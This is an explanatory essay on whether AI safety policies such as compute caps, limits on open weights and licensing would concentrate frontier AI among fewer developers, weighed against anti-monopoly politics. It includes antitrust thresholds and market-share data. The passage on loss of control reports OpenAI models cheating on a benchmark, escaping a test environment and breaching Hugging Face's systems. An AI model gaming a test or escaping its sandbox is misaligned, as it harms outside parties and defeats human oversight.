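# Anti-monopoly rhetoric and AI safety policies that favour fewer frontier developers

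## Anti-monopoly politics and AI safety policy

Since about 2023, two camps of critics have pressed governments to restrain the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety advocates fear that advanced systems could cause catastrophes, and they want public control over how companies develop them. Antimonopoly advocates object that a handful of technology companies already hold too much economic and political power. In 2026 groups from both camps signed joint statements, and safety advocates now speak readily of AI monopolies and Big Tech. But some policies that safety advocates favour could leave fewer frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These policies include limits on the free release of models, rules on computing power, compulsory testing before release, and a single joint project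 in place of competing firms.

### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust is the law against cartels, monopolisation and anticompetitive mergers. In the United States it rests mainly on the Sherman Act (1890), the Clayton Act (1914) and the Federal Trade Commission Act (1914). A cartel is an agreement between competitors to stop competing, such as one between two bakeries to charge the same price for bread. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice both enforce competition law. According to the FTC's public guide, the Sherman Act bans only unreasonable restraints of trade, but courts condemn a few kinds, including price fixing, without hearing any justification. Whether they would treat an agreement between AI developers to slow down in this way is much disputed. Private parties can sue as well as the government, and four subscribers to AI chatbots did so in September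 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Being large does not by itself make a firm guilty of monopolisation. According to the Department of Justice's *The Antitrust Laws*, the test is whether the firm gained or kept its market power by suppressing competition instead of winning customers on the merits. The Clayton Act also bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The FTC says the antitrust laws share the aim of protecting competition for the benefit of consumers, so that firms keep prices down and quality up.

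Antitrust law therefore does not require a minimum number of competitors. If three frontier developers got to the top by building better models, do not collude and have not bought up their rivals, they break none of these rules. A safety regulation that leaves only three developers need not break them either, provided that the government imposes it and the firms have not arranged it among themselves. Someone who objects to that outcome as "monopoly" must be appealing to something broader than antitrust law.

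### The older fear of private power

Antimonopoly is a political tradition that opposes concentrated private power and uses antitrust as one tool among several. Crane and Novak (2023), in *Democracy and the American Antimonopoly Tradition*, trace it to well before the Sherman Act and treat it as an argument about self-government more than about prices. They quote the legal scholar Robert Pitofsky, who thought one purpose of antitrust was to limit how far the private discretion of a few people "controls the welfare of all". On this view, a dominant company can be a threat even if its products are cheap and good, because it can buy influence over legislators or decide matters that citizens ought to decide.

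Antimonopolists have never agreed on a remedy. Jeffersonians distrusted both big business and big government, and wanted to stop the state from granting commercial favours. Theodore Roosevelt thought large firms were economically inevitable and wanted public agencies strong enough to counter them. The jurist Robert Bork later objected that a government that strong would itself endanger free markets and personal liberty. In AI policy, a follower of Roosevelt could accept a few frontier developers under a powerful regulator, whereas a Jeffersonian would dislike both the developers and the regulator.

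Bork's side prevailed in antitrust law for several decades, and courts and agencies came to judge cases by their effect on consumers and economic efficiency. The present anti-monopoly revival rejects that standard. *The Twilight of the Technocrats' Monopoly on Antitrust?*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that Congress meant the antitrust statutes to protect producers, workers and citizens too, and that the consumer standard rests on an "impoverished understanding of corporate power". The revivalists are often called New Brandeisians, after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. According to the magazine Prospect, they think the concentration of private power is America's basic problem. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, is the best known of them.

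In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman applies the antimonopoly tradition to AI by dividing the industry into layers. At the bottom are chips. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control the next layer, cloud computing. The model layer is more competitive, though even its newer firms are very rich, and the layer of consumer applications is more competitive still. Sitaraman's remedies, few of which involve breaking up companies, include barring firms from owning several layers at once, requiring owners of essential infrastructure to serve all customers on equal terms, and building publicly owned cloud capacity.

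### What AI safety advocates fear

Safety advocates have a different worry, that AI could do harm whoever controls it, or if nobody does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, covers both possibilities. Misuse means using AI to do harm, for example to break into computer systems or develop biological weapons. In one competition the report cites, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

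Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, published in February 2026, existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Five months later, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped a test environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The incident fell far short of permanent loss of control, but it made the fear considerably less hypothetical.

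Proposals to prevent such harms focus on a few companies because new dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, and few organisations can afford to train one. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator who wants to detect a danger before it spreads therefore needs to check only a few developers.

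Chips make the list easier to compile. Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres used to train and run it. For example, a rule could require cloud companies to report any customer who rents enough chips to train a very large model, much as pharmacists record purchases of certain cold medicines that can be made into methamphetamine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for this approach. Data and algorithms are hard to police because they are easy to copy, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Suppliers can withhold chips, and inspectors can count those already installed. Very few firms make the chips, so a rule need bind only a few suppliers.

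Sitaraman sees the bottleneck at ASML and TSMC as a problem, but the same bottleneck makes it easier to control AI through hardware. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of their own approach.

Open weights are the main way around any control applied to developers. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download, run and alter. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company, and it keeps the model even if the developer goes bankrupt. This independence worries safety advocates because nobody can recall the weights after release, users can remove safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot monitor what they do.

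The remaining fear is of race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to cut safety work because the one that slows down loses ground. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* of a "race to the bottom on safety" among AI developers. Huamani reports that senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. Anti-monopoly and AI safety thinking come closest to flat disagreement here, because antitrust law rests on the presumption that rivalry improves quality, whereas the theory of race dynamics is that rivalry can reduce safety.

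### How the two vocabularies met

Early exchanges between anti-monopoly and AI safety advocates were mostly hostile and centred on regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. For example, a licensing board of established hairdressers might demand ever longer training from newcomers. Capture is a larger risk in AI because officials know less about the technology than the companies do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers recognise their own ignorance and turn for expertise to dominant technology firms, which have their own interests. It uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as any process by which special interests affect state intervention. This broad definition covers an industry that buys its way out of rules as well as one that shapes them to keep rivals out.

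In 2023 the second kind worried people most. That November, Axios reported that Tim Wu, a former competition adviser to President Biden, had warned that the strictest AI regulation would leave only the giants and their closest partners in the field. Investors and smaller technology companies made a similar complaint about reporting duties in Biden's executive order on AI. A few months later, in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2024) outlined the parties to the debate. She attributed the warning of existential risk to industry insiders and prominent AI inventors, whose message she caricatured as "Regulate us!", and did not list safety campaigners outside the industry as a separate group. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of Big Tech, has similarly complained that most safety efforts were voluntary and industry-led,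 and that they drew governments closer to the companies.

By 2026 independent safety groups were seeking support from these critics, appealing to a shared distrust of self-regulation. The clearest result is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, announced in March. According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition drafted the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Under the heading "No Superintelligence Race", the signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The declaration's principles also include "No AI Monopolies" and "No Regulatory Capture", and for highly autonomous systems the signatories demand independent review before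 development begins, "not industry self-regulation". The signatories include the safety groups ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode, as well as Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and the Demand Progress Education Fund, which campaign against corporate power.

A common opponent also helped. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers want lighter regulation, and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The same month, a coalition of technology watchdogs, child-safety groups and AI safety organisations asked Democratic members of Congress to refuse the fund's endorsement. Their letter, which the Tech Oversight Project published as *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), lists power held by "a handful of technology companies" among the public's worries, along with harms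 to children and threats to jobs.

It is hard to tell from documents like these how deep the agreement goes. Crane and Novak observe that when people with very different ideas of democracy all denounce monopoly, they probably disagree about how it causes harm and how to remedy it. One signatory of the declaration, the Project Liberty Institute, noted in its endorsement that the "mechanisms for ensuring competitive AI ecosystems" would need elaboration.

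### The parties

Independent safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI campaign for binding limits on AI development and do not sell frontier models. The frontier labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, build those models and lobby over the rules that will govern them. Antimonopoly groups want to reduce private control over the technology. One of them, the Open Markets Institute, offered the Trump administration what it called an alternative approach to AI policy in its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025).

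Open-model developers and investors argue that free access to weights keeps the market competitive. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument in the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), while conceding that developers lose control of weights once they release them. The government officials who write and enforce the rules also have preferences. For example, the White House adviser David Sacks has championed open weights.

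Much of the argument wrongly treats the labs and the independent advocates as a single group. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown and for antitrust permission to coordinate it with rivals. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) called the request "a ruse", though it too supported safety talks of some kind. Both objections concern firms with a market position to protect, whereas PauseAI has no such position and would not profit from a rule that shut out new developers.

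The labs also differ on open weights. Axios describes Anthropic as the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier, while OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The distinction between labs and outsiders is not always clear. Five of the 19 people who wrote the compute governance paper, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI, and most of the others came from universities and independent institutes.

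Knowing who proposed a rule helps in judging their motives but reveals little about the rule's effects. A costly testing requirement burdens a small developer just as much whether a lab's lobbyist or a volunteer campaigner thought of it. Suppose a sincere signatory of the declaration secures strict review of every frontier model, and half the developers give up because they can't afford it. The remaining developers might be safer, but they would also be more powerful. This raises the question of whether someone can oppose concentrated corporate power and also want fewer frontier developers.

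## What counts as concentration in frontier AI

The answer depends partly on what "concentrated" means. People in this debate use the word for at least five things:

- shares of sales, which economists call market concentration;
- the number of organisations able to train a frontier model;
- control of the inputs, chiefly chips, cloud computing, data and skilled staff;
- access, meaning how many people can use a strong model, and on what terms;
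- political power, or the ability of a few people or bodies to decide matters that affect everyone, whatever their market share.

A company that dominates by one of these five measures often ranks high on the others, since money buys both chips and lobbying. But the measures can diverge, and a rule that increases concentration by one measure may not affect the others.

### How the five come apart

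Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts one firm's share of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, at about 86%. Many companies make models despite that dominance. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from a list of 36 major model providers when they traced the links between AI organisations. Chip sales could also become less concentrated without adding any developers. Google designs its own AI chips, and if it took half of Nvidia's business, the same labs would still be buying the chips.

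Open release widens access in a similar way. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. The revised version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites an August 2026 count by Hugging Face of more than 150,000 published derivatives of these models. A team that adapts Qwen to read Swahili contracts gains a strong model but not the chips, money or staff to train the next one, so it still depends on Alibaba for that.

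Skilled staff can move between firms without any change in the firms' sales. The technology policy scholar Matt Perault notes that Microsoft hired top talent from the startup Inflection, Amazon hired the co-founders of Adept, and Google hired the co-founders of Character.AI. He thinks such hires help competition by strengthening the firm that makes them. They may also remove a potential frontier developer without a merger.

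Political favour does not closely match sales either. In early 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic as a supplier while reaching an agreement with OpenAI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes this as a deliberate strategy to keep several vendors available and the threat of exclusion credible. Even so, Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).

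Frontier development can also be concentrated by country. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American organisations released 68. No single firm dominated the list, but two governments had jurisdiction over the makers of about nine in ten of the models.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates size from market power most sharply, using an imaginary economy in 2045. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and together have automated about 6% of the world economy. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about what a grocery chain earns, so none of them has market power in the economist's sense. Goldstein and Salib still call these companies "immensely powerful", and the older antimonopoly tradition objects to that kind of power.

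### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Regulators usually measure the concentration of sales with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a monopolist scores 10,000 (100²), while a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score.

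Suppose four labs each have 25% of sales. Each contributes 25² = 625, so the market scores 2,500. If two of them merge, the new firm has 50% and contributes 2,500. The other two still contribute 625 each, so the score rises to 3,750. The increase of 1,250 is twice the product of the merging firms' shares (2 × 25 × 25), and the same formula works for any merger.

The current US thresholds come from the 2023 Merger Guidelines. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it would raise the score by more than 100 and either leave it above 1,800 or give the merged firm more than 30% of the market. A merger of the two labs in the example would exceed the thresholds in both tests by a wide margin, though the labs could try to rebut the presumption.

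These guidelines date from the Biden administration but remain in use. Ferguson told FTC staff in February 2025 that they would apply until the agencies adopted revisions, and in January 2026 an FTC lawyer said the agency was relying on them to assess AI mergers (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). The 2010 guidelines called a market highly concentrated only above 2,500, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, and some writers on AI still use that older threshold.

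The thresholds apply only to mergers. If a safety rule drove two of the four labs out of business and the survivors shared the customers equally, the score would double to 5,000, but the guidelines would not apply. The score also depends on how one defines the market, since a firm with half of all coding assistant sales may have a tenth of all AI sales. The guidelines let the agencies count significant competitors instead of calculating the score when shares are hard to measure, or when there is a gap between the leaders and smaller rivals. Both conditions arguably hold for frontier AI.

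### The market in late 2026

Two companies lead by revenue. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, reached $81 billion by November 2026, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Anthropic was still behind at the end of 2025, when its run rate was $9 billion; OpenAI's was already $13 billion that August, as You and Bye report in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

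Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, and 70% of it went to two companies, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). If those two had equal shares, they would contribute 2,450 points to the index (2 × 35²). One is far ahead of the other, so the true score must be higher.

Broader measures of the model layer give lower concentration scores. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) covers inference services, in which companies charge customers for running models. Akimitsu uses traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models. The table compares these scores with Akimitsu's figures for the layers below the model layer.

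| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business coding tools | 70% (top two) | at least 2,450 | 2026 | Rojas; HHI calculated from the shares |
| Model inference services | 34% (OpenAI) | 2,086 | early 2026 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Model usage on OpenRouter | 19% | about 1,150 | July 2026 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
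| AI accelerators | 86% | not available | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 2025 | Akimitsu |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls its score of 2,086 "moderately concentrated", following the 2010 guidelines, but the guidelines now in force would classify the market as highly concentrated. Akimitsu's lower figure probably understates the concentration of sales, because OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around and its data exclude direct contracts, such as a bank's with Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the platform's activity in July 2026, while much of the money was going to two American labs.

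Counts of developers vary just as much. Akimitsu's concentration score, based on the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025, is about 490, equivalent to some 20 equal-sized organisations. Goldstein and Salib name only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI" at the leading edge. A sample with 164 "frontier" models in one year must include many that were never close to the best. Goldstein and Salib's list is closer to what safety advocates mean when they talk about regulating the frontier.

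Cen and colleagues count publicly documented ties between companies, such as supply deals, investments and partnerships, rather than sales. The best-connected tenth of companies held about 80% of the ties. Concentration was highest in computing hardware, followed by models. They conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join. However, one of their three measures, the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, also rose, which would suggest falling concentration. Their method also gives huge and small chip contracts the same weight.

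Despite their differences, these sources agree that chips are more concentrated than models. Akimitsu concludes that the competition debate is focused on the wrong layer, and that antitrust law cannot address the worst bottlenecks because they are abroad or under state control. That applies to ASML and TSMC but not to Nvidia, an American company that the Department of Justice was investigating in 2025, as Felstead notes.

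### Does frontier AI tend towards monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is an example, since a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes under the same streets. If frontier AI is a natural monopoly, the number of developers will tend to shrink even without safety policies that favour fewer of them.

Law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania think the frontier AI market may be a natural monopoly. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, but answering one more question costs very little, so a firm's average cost per answer falls as it gains customers. Those customers also supply data that improve the model, which attracts more customers. RAND, a research institute, likewise found in 2024 that the market had some characteristics of a natural monopoly.

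*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) formalises the data argument. Its central ratio, η/μ, is roughly how strongly a model's use improves its quality, divided by how quickly data go stale. Several firms can coexist until the ratio passes a certain threshold, after which the leader's advantage compounds and the industry drifts towards natural monopoly. The paper argues that early models fell below the threshold because they learned from public text that anyone could collect, whereas human feedback and synthetic data (training material that models generate) push the industry over it. It proposes a tax on data or compulsory sharing as the remedy. The result depends on the premise that use greatly improves a model, which the equations can't establish.

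A separate worry is that control of inputs could limit competition even if AI were not a natural monopoly. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, expects the industry to become less competitive because established technology companies control computing power, data, models and distribution channels. Sitaraman gives the example of a cloud company that can favour its own models over those of a rival that rents its servers.

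Goldstein and Salib's essay, published in the Minnesota Law Review in April 2026, is the fullest reply to the natural-monopoly argument. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety and sympathise with fears of catastrophe, so the essay is not typical industry advocacy. They argue that a fixed cost deters rivals only if it is large relative to the market. In their illustration, a lab spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering queries, and takes in more than $10 billion, which leaves room for several firms.

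They also think that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that training costs halve about every eight months. Performance also rises so slowly with computing power that a model almost as good as the best costs far less to train. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which outperformed GPT-4, though this figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible. Prices have fallen accordingly. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) for o3 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

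Goldstein and Salib directly contradict *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* on user data. They argue that labs now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This makes well-designed problems the scarce resource, and a lab can write those without customers. They concede that data from use might matter again for tasks such as an electrician's, where a model would have to learn from people at work. Synthetic data don't fit either account neatly, since a lab needs a strong model to generate them but not necessarily a popular one.

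Ease of switching is another reason to doubt that one firm will take the whole market. Perault, who discloses that he consults for technology firms, pointed out in 2024 that people could put the same question to several chatbots and lost little by switching. Switching may be harder for businesses. The companies behind the July 2026 open-weights letter argued that open models help customers avoid lock-in, which suggests that some customers find it hard to leave a provider. Truth on the Market's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* argues that the established giants have not won, since the most visible leader in consumer AI is OpenAI.

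The evidence so far supports the sceptics of natural monopoly, with some reservations. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the concentration score for inference services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 three years later, and DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% of the market in 18 months. But most of the fall came early, as rivals entered a market that OpenAI had almost to itself, and the score fell by only about 200 points in the final year. The top four firms still held 81% of the market.

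Goldstein and Salib's cost figures are also already out of date. Parekh puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. These sums presumably cover many years and pay for serving customers as well as training, so they aren't directly comparable to the $1 billion in the essay's example. Still, a newcomer to the frontier would have to find financing for a commitment on roughly that scale. And if models a few months behind were good substitutes, it is hard to see how the two leaders could have raised their combined run rate from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Cheap followers seem much better at holding down the price of last year's abilities than at competing for current customers. That pattern fits a lasting oligopoly better than either monopoly or open competition.

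Goldstein and Salib would not be very worried by an oligopoly. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for the view that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition, and suggest that about four firms at the frontier may be near the ideal. Corrigan accepts this view but worries about too little competition. AT&T used the profits of its telephone monopoly to fund Bell Labs, then kept inventions such as the answering machine off the market because they threatened its business. Many of the lab's discoveries reached the public only after an antitrust settlement in 1956 forced the company to license its patents.

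Goldstein and Salib's optimism depends on competition from firms behind the frontier, and the ones they name (Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen) develop open-weight models. If Goldstein and Salib are right, open release limits what frontier firms can charge, even though it adds no firms to the frontier. A safety policy that restricted open release would then weaken the main check on those firms' prices.

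## The charge that safety advocates contradict themselves

Limits on open release are one of several safety policies that could end up protecting the companies that safety advocates criticise. Opponents conclude that the advocates contradict themselves. Their argument has three premises:

1. Safety advocates hold that concentrated corporate control of AI is harmful.
2. The policies they favour would reduce the number of frontier developers or discourage new ones.
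3. Fewer frontier developers means more concentrated control.

If all three are true, safety advocates support policies that would worsen a harm they complain about. But safety groups make very different demands, so an argument that works against one may fail against another.

### What six groups have asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) comes closest to the critics' description. The institute opposes "stifling near-monopolies" in AI and favours "many-participant competitive markets". It also supports licensing, a pause on frontier experiments, and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence.

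The following March its chief government affairs officer put similar demands to the Trump administration in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025). He asked the antitrust agencies to stop AI development from consolidating under "a small handful of tech monopolies". He also asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, and for export controls on the most dangerous models, with no exception for open-source releases. Large clusters of chips running those models would need a licence, and would shut down automatically if the licence lapsed.

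Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ask for much less. Encode's *Our values and priorities* lists preventing "extreme power concentration" among the group's aims. Encode sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring frontier companies to disclose their safety measures, and later helped pass an Illinois law that requires outside audits.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also attacks large companies. In the press release *ARI President Brad Carson Details How White House AI Framework Fails Kids*, Rocco accused the administration of letting "Big Tech off the hook". ARI's *Our Priorities* includes export controls on chips and model weights, identity checks on cloud customers, and public computing power for academic researchers.

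*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan for federal law, covers only "a handful" of developers. It would apply to a company that has spent $100 million on training in a year and started training a model that needs at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run. These developers would have to meet federal safety standards, and senior officials could halt a dangerous project for 72 hours before asking a court for more time.

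The other three groups want to stop frontier development, at least for a while. PauseAI (2024) proposes an international agency that would approve large training runs and refuse any above 10²⁵ FLOP unless the developer could guarantee safety. It would also consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods.

ControlAI's demands have varied. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended a global cap on training compute and a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (Leahy and Alfour, 2026) called for an international ban on superintelligence that would apply to everyone, but opposed a ban on new data centres in the United States alone.

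The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training models above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²². It would also allow monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices.

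| Group | On corporate power | On open weights | On compute | On the number of frontier projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Opposes "near-monopolies"; wants antitrust enforcement | Export controls on the most dangerous models, open ones included | Licences for large chip clusters | No superintelligence projects for at least 15 years |
| Encode | Wants to prevent "extreme power concentration" | No restriction among its stated priorities | No cap among its stated priorities | No limit; disclosure and audits |
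| ARI | Accuses the White House of going easy on Big Tech | Export controls on weights | Reporting by large data centres | No limit; emergency power to halt a project |
| ControlAI | Says unregulated AI companies endanger national security | Criticises open releases as gifts to adversaries | Global cap on training (2023) | One consortium (2023); no superintelligence projects (2026) |
| PauseAI | Says no single company or country should control superintelligence | Approval before deployment; possible limits on publishing methods | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | None beyond the limit until safety is assured |
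| MIRI | Lists extreme concentration of power among AI's dangers | Same training cap for open and closed models | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | None |

### How well the premises hold

All six groups object to concentrated power in some form, though for several it is a secondary worry. Leahy and Alfour complain mainly that American companies hand strategic technology to foreign rivals. They also warn that companies could use powerful AI to seize power from the government, and quote Amodei to that effect. Scher and colleagues count extreme concentration of power among the catastrophes that humanity could probably survive, and consider a takeover by AI itself far worse.

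Critics are right that some safety advocates use anti-monopoly rhetoric. ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode all signed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which includes "No AI Monopolies". Advocates often do oppose monopolies while supporting policies that favour fewer frontier developers, and Van Beek's advice contains both positions.

The claim that safety policies would leave fewer frontier developers is weakest against Encode and ARI. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), ARI chose thresholds of $100 million in training costs or $500 million in revenue so that "small tech" would be exempt. A new company would still have to comply once it neared the frontier, but by then it would have raised a lot of money. Van Beek's proposed chip licences might discourage newcomers, but the stricter merger review he also wanted might keep some of them independent.

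A strict training cap would stop every company from training new frontier models, but it could still favour existing developers. Scher and colleagues want people to go on using existing AI, so companies could keep selling models they trained before the ban, while a newcomer could not legally train an equivalent. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about four times the permitted compute to train. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also allow existing models a little further training, up to 10²³ FLOP.

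The cap would therefore protect established companies from new rivals, but it would also deny them the stronger models their growth depends on. Better algorithms might help a newcomer catch up within the limit, but Scher and colleagues would restrict research on those too. The companies leading when the cap took effect would probably keep their lead but be unable to extend it.

Having fewer developers does not automatically concentrate control. Suppose four labs can each release whatever they like, and a new law lets a regulator block dangerous models. If one lab gives up because of the cost, three remain, but each has less freedom to decide matters for everyone else. Losing a developer does concentrate control if nothing else changes, but safety rules are meant to change what developers may do.

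Someone else would have to hold the power taken from companies. Scher and colleagues would give it first to a council of the United States and China, which could admit other countries later. They want few members so that the council can act quickly. The draft treaty has a council of 15, five of them permanent members of the UN Security Council, and two-thirds of the council could approve exceptions to the training cap. Neither arrangement would do much to reassure an antimonopolist in the Jeffersonian tradition, because the labs would have less power but a few governments would decide who may build advanced AI.

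### Contradiction, trade-off or bad faith

People who make the charge may mean that the advocates hold logically inconsistent views, are hiding a downside, or are insincere.

The charge mostly fails as a claim about logic. Two demands contradict each other only if nothing could satisfy both, and a person can consistently want many competing chemical companies and none that makes nerve gas. The Future of Life Institute draws a similar distinction. It thinks AI can deliver most of its benefits, such as medical research and tutoring, without superintelligence, so it can want many companies selling those products and none working at the frontier. The distinction is much harder to draw in AI than in chemicals, because the general models that companies sell today are also steps towards the systems the institute wants to ban.

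ControlAI's 2023 plan had a more serious inconsistency, though monopoly did not cause it. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* objected to an exemption that would have let MAGIC train models above the cap. The reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an international consortium would not know either. Leahy and Alfour avoid this problem by asking for a ban without naming a favoured builder.

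The charge is stronger as a complaint about an unstated trade-off. Van Beek writes that consolidation increases the risk of losing control of AI, which would make antitrust a safety measure. The theory of race dynamics suggests the reverse, since having fewer rivals should put less pressure on each developer to cut corners. Someone who believes that theory has to choose between more competition and more safety. Van Beek asks for both without saying which should take priority.

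Other advocates are more open about the drawbacks of what they propose. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", gives up America's lead in AI and imposes costs on industry. They judge these drawbacks to be smaller than the danger of carrying on as now.

Some critics deny that the trade-off exists. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation, and that more researchers will find more errors. He proposes an open research commons with enough resources to work at the frontier. The disagreement is about whether people will have a chance to correct the worst errors. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study crashes, but MIRI's researchers expect that humanity could not recover from a mistake with superintelligence.

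Critics who allege insincerity usually borrow the "Baptists and bootleggers" model, which the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983. His example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day each week without legal competition. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI company executives as the bootleggers.

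The Baptists in Yandle's story are sincere, and Sunday closing may have reduced drinking whoever profited from it. The model therefore doesn't show that campaigners are lying or that the law is bad. It is useful as a warning that companies may shape a law's details, since campaigners tend to care that the law passes, while companies have the lawyers and the motive to fight over each clause. A safety group could win the testing law it wanted and find that the largest labs had shaped the tests.

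### Who has pressed the charge

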